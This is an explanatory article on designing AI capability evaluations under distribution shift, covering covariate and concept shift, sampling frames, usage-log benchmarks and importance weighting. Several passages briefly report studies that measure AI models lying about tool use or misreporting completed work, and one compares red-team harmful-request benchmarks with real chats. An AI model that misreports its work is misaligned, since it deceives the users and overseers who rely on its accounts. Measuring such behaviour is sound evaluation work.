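# Designing AI capability evaluations when test and deployment distributions differ

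## What does a benchmark score estimate, and when does it mislead?

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of questions or tasks, score each attempt, and usually report the average. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks given to many models. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a prominent benchmark made up of 500 real problems from twelve popular Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the code and a description, and must write a patch that passes the project's tests.

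People mostly use the score on those 500 problems to predict how the model will do on other work, which is a statistical inference. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out the usual justification: the average error on a benchmark estimates the expected error on unseen data sampled at random, provided the benchmark is large enough and independent of the model. This justification does not cover unseen data that come from a different distribution than the benchmark.

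Some notation makes this exact. An evaluation point is one prompt or task on which evaluators test and score a model. Write x for the kind of input, such as its length or subject. The success function m(x) is the model's expected score on inputs of kind x; for tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is the chance of passing. The test distribution P gives the share of each kind in the evaluation. The deployment distribution Q gives its share in the use about which someone wants to make a claim. A plain benchmark average estimates the sum of P(x) m(x) over all kinds of input, while the quantity of interest is

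deployment score = Σ Q(x) m(x).

Suppose a hypothetical model does well on short tasks and badly on long ones, and the test set contains mostly short tasks.

| Kind of task | Success m(x) | Share in test P(x) | Share in deployment Q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Long | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The test score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and the deployment score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The scoring is correct, and a larger test would estimate the 0.80 more precisely without reducing the 25-point gap. For pass-or-fail scores, the standard error of an average s over n random tasks is √(s(1 − s)/n). With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.88. With 10,000 tasks, the interval shrinks to 0.792–0.808.

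The share of long tasks rises by 0.5 between test and deployment, and the success rate on them is 0.5 lower than on other tasks, so the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A change in the task mix therefore creates a gap only to the extent that success rates differ between the kinds of task whose shares change.

A different mix of tasks can change a model's average score a lot or only a little. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page from the testing company Vals AI, breaks scores down by how long each task would take a human engineer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88% of the 194 tasks under 15 minutes, 75% of the 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, 40% of the 42 between one and four hours, and none of the three longer ones. Its overall score was 76.4%, but 91% of the benchmark's tasks take under an hour. If 70% of a user's tasks took over an hour, the same success rates would average about 51%, give or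 take ten points because the benchmark has only 45 tasks of that length. By September 2026, the leading models did almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, so the same change of mix would lower Claude Opus 5's score only from 97% to about 93%.

### Four sources of error

Sampling noise comes from testing on a limited number of tasks, a limited number of times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as random draws from a much larger hypothetical pool. He splits the variance of the average score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the model's answers to each question. Suppose in the invented example that every short task has a 0.9 chance of success and every long one 0.4. The choice of tasks then contributes 0.04 and the randomness of answers 0.12, and dividing their total, 0.16, by the number of tasks gives the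 variance of the average. Running each task many times shrinks only the 0.12. With 100 tasks, unlimited repeats would cut the standard error from 0.04 to 0.02, and reducing it further would require more tasks.

A benchmark score is noisier than it looks when the questions are related. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model's answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of a real model's score tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

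The worked example shows covariate shift, because P and Q differ but m(x) is the same in both settings. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outcomes given an input stays fixed. For an average score, only the expected outcome given an input needs to stay fixed. The SWE-bench figures fit this description if we assume that a two-hour task in the benchmark is as hard for the model as a two-hour task in use. Evaluators can correct for covariate shift by testing on tasks in the same proportions as in deployment, or by multiplying each score by its importance weight, Q(x)/P(x).

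Concept shift means that m(x) differs between test and deployment. Suppose that in use the invented model succeeds on only 70% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. The true deployment score is then 0.42, but an evaluator who had corrected for the mix of short and long tasks would still report 0.55. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the Berkeley research non-profit METR, gives a real example. Project maintainers accepted AI-written patches at rates about 24 percentage points below the automated pass rates on the same coding issues, after METR scaled both by how human-written patches had fared. Correcting for concept shift requires newly scored examples. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest kind of shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to outcomes.

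Whether a difference between test and deployment counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which task features x includes. If x includes only length, and long tasks are vaguer in deployment than in the test, then m(long) changes, which is concept shift. If x also includes vagueness, the same difference may be covariate shift, provided the test contains some vague tasks.

Misspecification can arise when evaluators fit a formula, such as a straight line or an S-shaped curve, to the scores instead of estimating success on each kind of input separately. The formula is the working model, and misspecification is a difference between it and the true success function that more data does not remove. Suppose the invented example also includes medium-length tasks, halfway between short and long on the chosen scale, with 80% success. A straight line through the short and medium results predicts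 70% success on long tasks, but the true rate is 40%. A line through the short and long results predicts 65% on medium tasks. Each line fits its own data perfectly, and adding more tasks of the same lengths would not change either prediction.

Buja, Berk and colleagues proved the general version for linear fits in *Models as Approximations I* (2014). When two sets of inputs share one true curve, the best-fitting line can depend on where the inputs lie if and only if that curve is not straight. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification as this dependence. Almost any curve looks straight over a narrow range, so a test set of similar tasks may not reveal the problem.

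METR's best-known measurement is a case in point. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the working model for the chance that an AI completes a task is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, a flat stretch that METR's formula cannot fit. The flexible fits predicted held-out results better than METR's formula on all twelve measures they used.

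The misfit can distort the curve far from where it occurs. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. Such failures are nearly impossible under the logistic curve, so fitting them makes the curve shallower and moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's record.

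### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Imagine repeating an entire evaluation many times, with fresh tasks from the same mix. The variance of the estimate is the average squared distance of the results from their own mean. The bias is the distance between that mean and the quantity the evaluator wants. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, combines them:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

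Sampling noise adds variance, while the other three sources of error mostly add bias, which an ordinary error bar does not include. For the invented model, the bias is 0.25, which contributes 0.0625 to the mean squared error. Sampling variance adds 0.0016 with 100 tasks and 0.000016 with 10,000, so the larger test reduces the total only from 0.0641 to about 0.0625.

A random sample of n deployment tasks has no bias and a variance of 0.55 × 0.45/n. With only four tasks, the variance is 0.062, already below the benchmark's squared bias of 0.0625. Four tasks are far too few to base a decision on, and by this measure the benchmark is no better at any size. The comparison depends heavily on the bias, though. For Claude Opus 5, which has a gap of about four points under the mix above, matching the 500-task benchmark would take roughly 40 deployment tasks.

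Survey researchers know the effect well. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) examined a Facebook-based survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week from American adults in 2021. By April of that year, after accounting for bias, the survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A poll of 1,000 people, carefully designed to be representative, came close to the official figures.

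### Three targets

Bias is always bias relative to a target, and evaluators have at least three to choose from.

The narrowest quantity to estimate is the score on a fixed benchmark, which NIST's *New Report*, a summary from the US standards agency, calls benchmark accuracy. The tasks are then the whole population of interest, so the only noise is in the model's answers, and evaluators can make it as small as they like by repeating runs. NIST contrasts this with generalized accuracy, the expected score over the wider universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy needs a wider error bar because a different draw of questions would have given a different score, so some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The wider universe still has the same mix of questions as the benchmark, so in the invented example the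 target value is 0.80 for both kinds of accuracy.

A system's score on a deployment population is a different quantity from its benchmark score, and estimating it requires specifying that population. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, distinguishes the mix of tasks a leaderboard happened to use from a stated target mix, and computes the target score by weighting the success rate in each group of tasks by its target share. Among the 45 possible pairings of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, Huang classed one as sensitive to the choice of target and five as stable. In the other 39, the difference was too small or too uncertain to call. Noise therefore limited comparisons between closely ranked entries more than the choice of target did, but the mix alone can make a claim about the absolute level of success far off.

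The third target is a curve of success against some property of the task, such as METR's curve for human completion time. A curve is easier to apply to other tasks than a single average, since users who know the lengths of their own tasks can average the curve over them. But it still depends on which tasks were included. Nguyen and Fithian define the curve's height at a given length as the average success over tasks of that length *in a particular task distribution*. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear success criteria. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set. METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.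 METR rated the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

### What evaluators choose and what they assume

Once the target is settled, an evaluator chooses which inputs enter the test and how often (the design), how many times the model attempts each one, how much weight each score carries, and which estimator turns the scores into an answer (a plain average, a weighted average or a fitted curve). Repeated attempts reduce only the randomness of the model's answers. The choice of inputs and weights can remove covariate shift. A simple fitted curve has low variance because it uses all the data for each estimate, but it is biased wherever its shape is wrong.

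The remaining conditions are assumptions. Someone must know or guess Q. The model must not have learned the test items in training, which is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified, whose projects and past fixes are all public. Every kind of input that occurs in deployment must have some chance of being in the test, a condition called overlap, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of task that nobody tested. Finally, m(x) must be the same in deployment as in the test.

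That last assumption is the hardest to check, because the test scores provide no evidence about it. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied AI models that grade other models' answers and attach a probability to each grade. They proved that scored examples from one domain plus unscored examples from another cannot guarantee that the probabilities will be right in the new domain, unless one assumes limits on how outcomes differ between the two. A few scored examples from the new domain helped a good deal. A correction fitted to sixteen of them did harm at a rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for one carried over from the old domain.

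## How far do benchmarks differ from real use?

Few benchmarks use questions drawn at random from the work that people later use the scores to predict. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and recorded how their items were chosen. The search started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445, and answered the same list of questions about each. On the 46 papers that two experts coded, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

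Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any items at random from a defined space of tasks, and 7.0% used random draws alone. Authors more often picked items deliberately to cover a space of tasks (55.2% did so at least in part) or kept whatever passed a set of rules (46.2%). Convenience sampling, which means taking data already at hand, was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks and part of the method in another 27.0%.

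Convenience sampling can introduce unintended bias. The reviewers give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score does not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Random sampling does not guarantee a match with real use either, since a random draw represents only the collection it came from. One benchmark in the review tests whether models can rewrite informal text as academic prose. Its samples of informal text come from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and may differ from the drafts people paste into a chatbot. Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers only conference papers, so it omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

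### Measured gaps between tests and use

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, focus heavily on programming. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 such benchmarks with the US labor market. A language model matched benchmark tasks to entries in O\*NET, the US government's database of what workers do in each occupation. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

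Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% and 70% of the work in those fields is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to benchmark authors favoring fields where they can state a task clearly and check the result easily.

Employment is only one possible target, though. A coding assistant's users mostly write code, so a benchmark of programming tasks may suit them well. Records of what people ask AI to do offer a more direct comparison. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) used surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses: summarizing, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. It matched existing benchmarks to only four.

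Gaps also appear within a single application. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic questions with questions that real users gave in a survey, for a system that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The users wrote short queries, often a single phrase, and asked repeatedly about a few matters such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Nearly half of their questions needed live data or a refusal, which standard synthetic tests do not cover. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the users' questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. A representative test can therefore be easy to pass without skill, and evaluators should report the score of such a trivial strategy.

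Safety benchmarks differ from ordinary use by design. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million chatbot conversations. Average similarity was about 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Measuring shared vocabulary and measuring closeness in meaning gave nearly the same figures. By two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the chat queries.

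Kaur points out that a benchmark of attacks could be far from everyday chat and still close to what real attackers type. Testing this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Part of the gap between the benchmark and everyday chat may also reflect how varied everyday chat is, since even two random chatbot queries have little in common.

A change in the mix of tasks affects a score only where success rates differ, so similarity between prompts does not show how far off the score will be. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes a measure more closely tied to the score. It places tasks on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the benchmark would have to move, and how far, to match the target mix. In the invented example, if difficulty means the model's failure rate, half the test set would move from 0.1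 (short tasks) to 0.6 (long tasks). The distance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the gap between the test and deployment scores. The paper proves that this distance controls how much a mismatch can distort the difference between two models' scores, a distortion that in severe cases changes their order.

### How much prompts vary between people, places and times

Real use spans more than one distribution. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies this variation using a method called LENS. The data come from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for sharing their transcripts.

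The researchers formed 192 pairs, each with training prompts from one period, user group or location and test prompts from another. User groups differed in when people started using the chatbot and how many queries they sent per day. The researchers trained three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of prompts and replies, producing 81 models. For each pair, they compared the model trained on the mismatched prompts with one built from the same base model but trained on other prompts from the same period, user group or location as the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

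The main shift measure, MAUVE, compares how two sets of texts are distributed in a language model's internal representation. Scores range from near 0 (little overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). Random splits of the WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

| What differs between training and test | Pairs | Similarity (MAUVE) | Mismatched model loses | Mismatched model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
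| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate over all pairs was 73%. MAUVE measured the smallest shift between user groups, but mismatched models lost almost as often there as between locations, so a small measured shift does not guarantee a small effect. Three other measures gave weaker signals. One of them, perplexity, measures how poorly the trained model predicts the new prompts, and it barely differed from its value on random splits.

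The milder losses over time may be partly due to the study design. A model trained on months 0 to 2 was compared with one trained on, say, months 0 to 5, so their training periods overlapped. The comparisons across user groups and locations had no such overlap. Within the time comparisons, both the shift and the losses grew as the gap between training and test lengthened.

LENS bears only indirectly on benchmark scores, because it compares training data with later prompts, not benchmark items with real use. Its head-to-head results also don't show how far the success rate falls, since a model could lose 88% of comparisons with answers that are only slightly worse. The study is good evidence that prompts vary with who is asking, where and when, but it doesn't measure how much a benchmark score would change.

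### Drawing a benchmark from a sampling frame

A sampling frame, a list of everything that could enter a sample, lets evaluators say what population a score describes. Suppose a company wants to know how well the invented model would handle the tasks its staff send to an AI assistant.

1. **Name the population.** "Office work" is too vague to sample from. "Every task that staff sent in October" is a list.
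2. **Divide it into strata.** Strata are groups whose success rates probably differ, here short and long tasks. Counting them gives the deployment shares, 30% and 70%.
3. **Draw at random within each stratum.** A proportional sample of 200 tasks would have 60 short and 140 long ones.
4. **Record what filtering removes.** For each stratum, note how many tasks evaluators dropped and why.

The proportional sample is unbiased, like a simple random one, but its standard error is 3.1 points instead of 3.5 because the split between short and long tasks doesn't vary by chance.

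Filtering can undo this work. Suppose graders cannot score half of the long tasks, so the evaluators drop them before sampling. The remaining tasks are 46% short and 54% long, and the model's expected score rises from 55% to 63%. If the evaluators recorded what they removed, they could restore the original mix with weights. But the tasks that are hard to grade may also be harder for the model. If it succeeds on 60% of the gradable long tasks and 20% of the others, the reweighted score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69, which is 14 points too high. To detect that error, the evaluators must score some of the dropped tasks another way, for instance by paying experts to review them.

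Evaluators often want more rare cases than a proportional sample contains. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on long histories of real conversations, handles this well by drawing two separate strata from all the messages that users wrote in the collection. The first has 1,227 messages, drawn without regard to whether a good reply requires remembering earlier conversations, and every rate that describes the traffic comes from this stratum alone. The second has 373 messages that do require memory, found by searching 11,581 unused ones. An average over both strata would describe neither ordinary traffic nor the harder cases.

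Other sampling methods favor coverage. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a dataset of calls about patients' insurance plans, uses quotas based on features such as call length and outcome. It fills any shortfall in one group with calls from a similar group. According to the paper, the resulting sample aims for coverage and does not follow the proportions of real traffic.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes test sets built from a company's AI requests. The sampler repeatedly adds the query least similar to those already chosen, so the test set overrepresents rare queries. The set is useful for finding failures, but its unweighted average score is a poor estimate of success on the company's traffic.

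### Benchmarks from usage logs

A benchmark built from real prompts can still be unrepresentative if the prompts are heavily filtered. In *WildBench* (2024), Lin, Deng and colleagues selected 1,024 tasks from WildChat. They removed very short and very long queries, conversations of more than five turns, non-English text, toxic content and near-duplicates, and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three language models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks to roughly match WildChat's mix of topics, and human reviewers removed nonsensical ones.

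WildBench matches the topics of real use better than ArenaHard, another benchmark of real user queries, or the older AlpacaEval. Coding and debugging make up over 57% of ArenaHard, while coding makes up only 6% of AlpacaEval. But WildBench still leaves out the easy tasks within each topic. A test that includes hard requests like "write a business simulation game" but not easy ones like "write an email" will understate success on everyday writing and coding. WildBench represents difficult, inoffensive, English-language requests from people willing to share their chats.

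Keeping one conversation per device also changes the population from conversations to devices, so a person who uses the chatbot all day counts as much as someone who tried it once. One statistical reason to limit heavy users is that their conversations resemble one another. *RAW* (2026), a study of when chatbots refuse requests, examined a group of WildChat conversations in which 76% came from repeat users. Accounting for this multiplied the standard error by 6.55. Researchers can't make that correction for LMSYS-Chat-1M because its public release has no user identifiers. The release also lacks timestamps, and its conversations come from a research demo where visitors choose which model to try.

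AI companies have better logs than outsiders do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) describes how OpenAI uses its logs to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers sample user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the reply for problems such as lying about the use of tools. The researchers measure misbehavior, but capability evaluations have the same sampling problem.

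The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For privacy, it used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded Temporary Chats. It also left out conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the API, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For technical reasons, it excluded conversations with file attachments. The missing conversations probably include much professional work. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent the conversations that remained after these exclusions.

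Even so, the uniform sample predicted changes better than prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. In 13 comparisons where the real rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the selected prompts 7 times. Forecasting the size of each rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the sample was closer than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average error on the study's preregistered measure was no lower than that assumption's.

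Difficult prompts are still useful for tracking progress on known failures. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports results on real conversations chosen for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Benchmarks from lists of occupational tasks

Usage logs cover only what people already ask AI to do, so evaluators interested in work that AI might take on later can start from a list of occupations. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations. According to Wang and colleagues, the 220 public tasks reach 48% of the job families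 in O\*NET, compared with 13% for SWE-bench, and none of the other 42 agent benchmarks they studied reaches more than GDPval.

GDPval covers well-paid computer work in large sectors. It leaves out physical work and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Its selection criteria determine the occupations, but the experts chose which of their own tasks to write up, so the mix of tasks within each occupation may not be representative. The public set has five tasks for every occupation, regardless of the occupation's size, so a plain average over tasks does not weight occupations by employment or wages.

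GDPval's prompts are also clearer than most real assignments. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened versions and struggled to work out the missing context. A user who gives vague instructions should therefore expect worse results than GDPval suggests, even on the same kind of task.

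*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks to GDPval from 36 further occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The new tasks take an expert a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for GDPval's public tasks. According to the paper, the expanded collection is not a sample weighted by GDP.

A frame can also be based on the work people want to hand over. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in which over 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to do each of their duties. It covers 35 occupations with high ratings and large total wages, with 130 tasks built from duties that are digital and can be evaluated. For reporters, it tests checking facts across sources, while the GDPval task that Li and colleagues compare it with requires an edited article.

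JobBench also filters tasks by how well AI agents do on them. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents together met over 90% of the grading requirements. This catches faulty requirements that nobody could meet, but it also removes sound tasks that are beyond current agents, which makes the benchmark easier than the work it represents. Even so, the best single agent in May 2026 scored only 45.9% on the harder half of the accepted tasks.

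### Drift in use over time

Any frame describes use at a particular time. Seegmiller and Preum read WildChat prompts from different months and found that later ones tended to be longer and have more explicit formatting instructions, while earlier ones were more casual. WildChat covers little more than a year, so habits can change quickly.

Old prompts can still be useful. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had recent OpenAI models write new final replies. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in these replies with the rates in current ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years older than the traffic.

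For six kinds of misbehavior linked to agentic work, such as misreporting what the model had completed, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat has little agentic work to sample. About 67% of the conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were only a greeting.

Drift mattered much less over a few months. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behavior from conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. Using these older conversations accounted for an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. Their worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the test environment did not reproduce the live system closely enough. A sample a few months old may therefore be good enough for ordinary chat, and evaluators with a limited budget would do better to spend it on fresh agentic tasks and a realistic test environment.

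## When can scores be reweighted to match deployment?

Evaluators often have scores from a benchmark whose mix of tasks differs from that of deployment. Instead of collecting and grading a new sample from deployment, they can use importance weighting, which counts some of the existing scores more heavily than others so that the weighted test set has the same mix as deployment.

The method follows from multiplying and dividing by P(x):

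deployment score = Σ Q(x) m(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · m(x).

The last expression is an average over the test distribution, with each success rate multiplied by the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Evaluators can therefore estimate it from n test scores y₁, …, yₙ:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ.

The derivation relies on two of the assumptions listed earlier, that m(x) is the same in both settings and that the two distributions overlap. Overlap is needed because the formula divides by P(x). If both assumptions hold and the weights are exact, the estimate is unbiased.

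In the invented example, the weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for short tasks and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for long ones. With 500 test tasks:

| Kind of task | Tested | Passed | Weight | Tested × weight | Passed × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 400 | 360 | 0.375 | 150 | 135 |
| Long | 100 | 40 | 3.5 | 350 | 140 |
| Total | 500 | 400 | | 500 | 275 |

The unweighted score is 400/500 = 0.80, and the weighted one is 275/500 = 0.55, the true deployment score.

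The weights added up to exactly 500 because the test had exactly 100 long tasks. A random draw might have 80, and the weights would then total only 437.5. With the same success rates, the formula would give 0.51. The self-normalised form divides by the total weight instead of n:

estimate = Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ).

This gives 0.58 for the same draw and, unlike the first formula, cannot exceed 100%. It has a small bias that vanishes quickly as the sample grows (Elvira, 2018).

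Reweighting by stratum, the method used for the earlier SWE-bench Verified estimates, is even simpler. It multiplies each stratum's average score by that stratum's deployment share and adds the results, which gives 0.55 here no matter how many long tasks the sample contains. Computing the weights from the test set's actual shares gives the same estimate. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about 3.9 points for the first formula, 3.7 for the self-normalised one and 3.5 for reweighting by stratum.

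Anyone with task-level scores can reweight them if they know each task's share of deployment. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers report deployment-weighted scores for a few standard environments alongside the usual average.

### Weights for fitted curves

Survey statisticians have weighted responses in a similar way since the 1950s. The standard reference for covariate shift is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which weights each observation in proportion to Q(x)/P(x) when fitting a working model.

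Suppose a test has 50% short, 40% medium-length and 10% long tasks, with success rates of 90%, 80% and 40%. In deployment the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. An unweighted straight-line fit to the test scores predicts an average success rate of 65% in deployment, but the true rate is 58%. With enough data, a fit weighted to match the deployment shares gives the correct 58%. A straight line still can't match all three success rates, and the weighted one predicts 69% on medium-length tasks instead of 80%.

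If the working model is correctly specified, the weighted and unweighted fits approach the same curve, and the weights only add noise. Shimodaira showed that in large samples, weighting by the density ratio is best when the model is misspecified, and equal weighting is best when it is correct. In moderate samples, a weighting between these two can be best.

### The cost in precision

In the invented example, the 100 long tasks carry 70% of the weight, so the estimate depends mostly on a fifth of the data. The effective sample size measures this loss:

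effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Here the effective sample size is 500² / (400 × 0.375² + 100 × 3.5²) = 250,000/1,281 ≈ 195, or 39% of the 500 tasks. A random sample of 195 deployment tasks would have a standard error of 3.6 points, close to the 3.5 points for the stratum average. The two differ because the formula uses only the weights, not how much scores vary within each stratum.

Weighting is worth the loss of precision here because the unweighted score's 25-point bias gives it a mean squared error of about 0.063, compared with 0.0012 for the stratum average. If the bias had been two points, weighting would have increased the error. Reweighting the SWE-bench Verified scores earlier, for a user 70% of whose tasks take over an hour, reduced the effective sample size from 500 to about 90. Evaluators who can still choose their test tasks can avoid much of this loss of precision by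 including more of the kinds that are common in deployment.

Weights can also be far more uneven than in these examples. In *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on estimating averages by random sampling, Owen (2018) warns that importance weighting can give infinite variance. Suppose test task lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, and deployment task lengths follow one with a mean of two hours. Every length then has some chance of being tested, but the variance of the weights is infinite. A single very long task could dominate the estimate.

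### Tasks missing from the test

Suppose the test contains no long tasks. The first formula gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, the score if the model failed every long task. The self-normalised formula gives 0.90, which is correct only if the model does as well on long tasks as on short ones. The data are consistent with any deployment score from 0.27 to 0.97.

The effective sample size doesn't show whether the test is missing a kind of deployment task. All 500 tested tasks are short and have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 500, the maximum possible. Evaluators therefore need to check separately that each kind of deployment task appears in the test.

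A few long tasks would make the estimate possible but not precise. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a limit for this situation. Consider a kind of input that makes up a share α of deployment and β of the test, with scores that have a standard deviation of σ. Then

standard error ≥ σα/√(βn).

They derived the limit for comparing different models, but the same algebra applies to a change in the mix of tasks. In the invented example, α = 0.7, β = 0.2 and σ = 0.49, so the standard error is at least 3.4 points. If long tasks made up only 1% of the test, it would be at least 15 points. The denominator βn is the expected number of long tasks in the test, so testing more of them lowers this minimum.

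### Choosing which features to weight on

Overlap depends on what x includes. Suppose every test task dates from 2025 and every deployment task from 2026. If x includes the year, there is no overlap and the first formula gives zero. If the year makes no difference to success, evaluators can leave it out and weight by length alone. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to show that one irrelevant feature can make importance weighting fail.

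If the weights leave out a feature that does matter, such as vagueness in the earlier example, m(x) can differ between test and deployment, which violates the other condition. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyzes this problem for weights based on a language model's internal representation of a text. These weights don't correct for any relevant difference that the representation leaves out.

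Adding features to x makes it more plausible that m(x) is unchanged, but makes overlap harder. Chen and colleagues address this by asking users to write "slicing functions", which are yes-or-no questions about each input that reflect how they expect deployment to differ. For reviews of products or films, one function might check for the word "not". The method compares how often each combination of answers occurs in the two datasets and ignores everything else about the text.

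In tests on text and image classification, its estimates were up to three times as accurate as those from standard importance weighting when the slices captured the whole shift, and up to twice as accurate when they captured only part of it. The tests did not include chatbots or agents, but the approach suits any benchmark whose tasks people can label by length, subject or format.

### Estimating weights from text

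Without such labels, evaluators must estimate the weights from the prompts themselves. They usually start by turning each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

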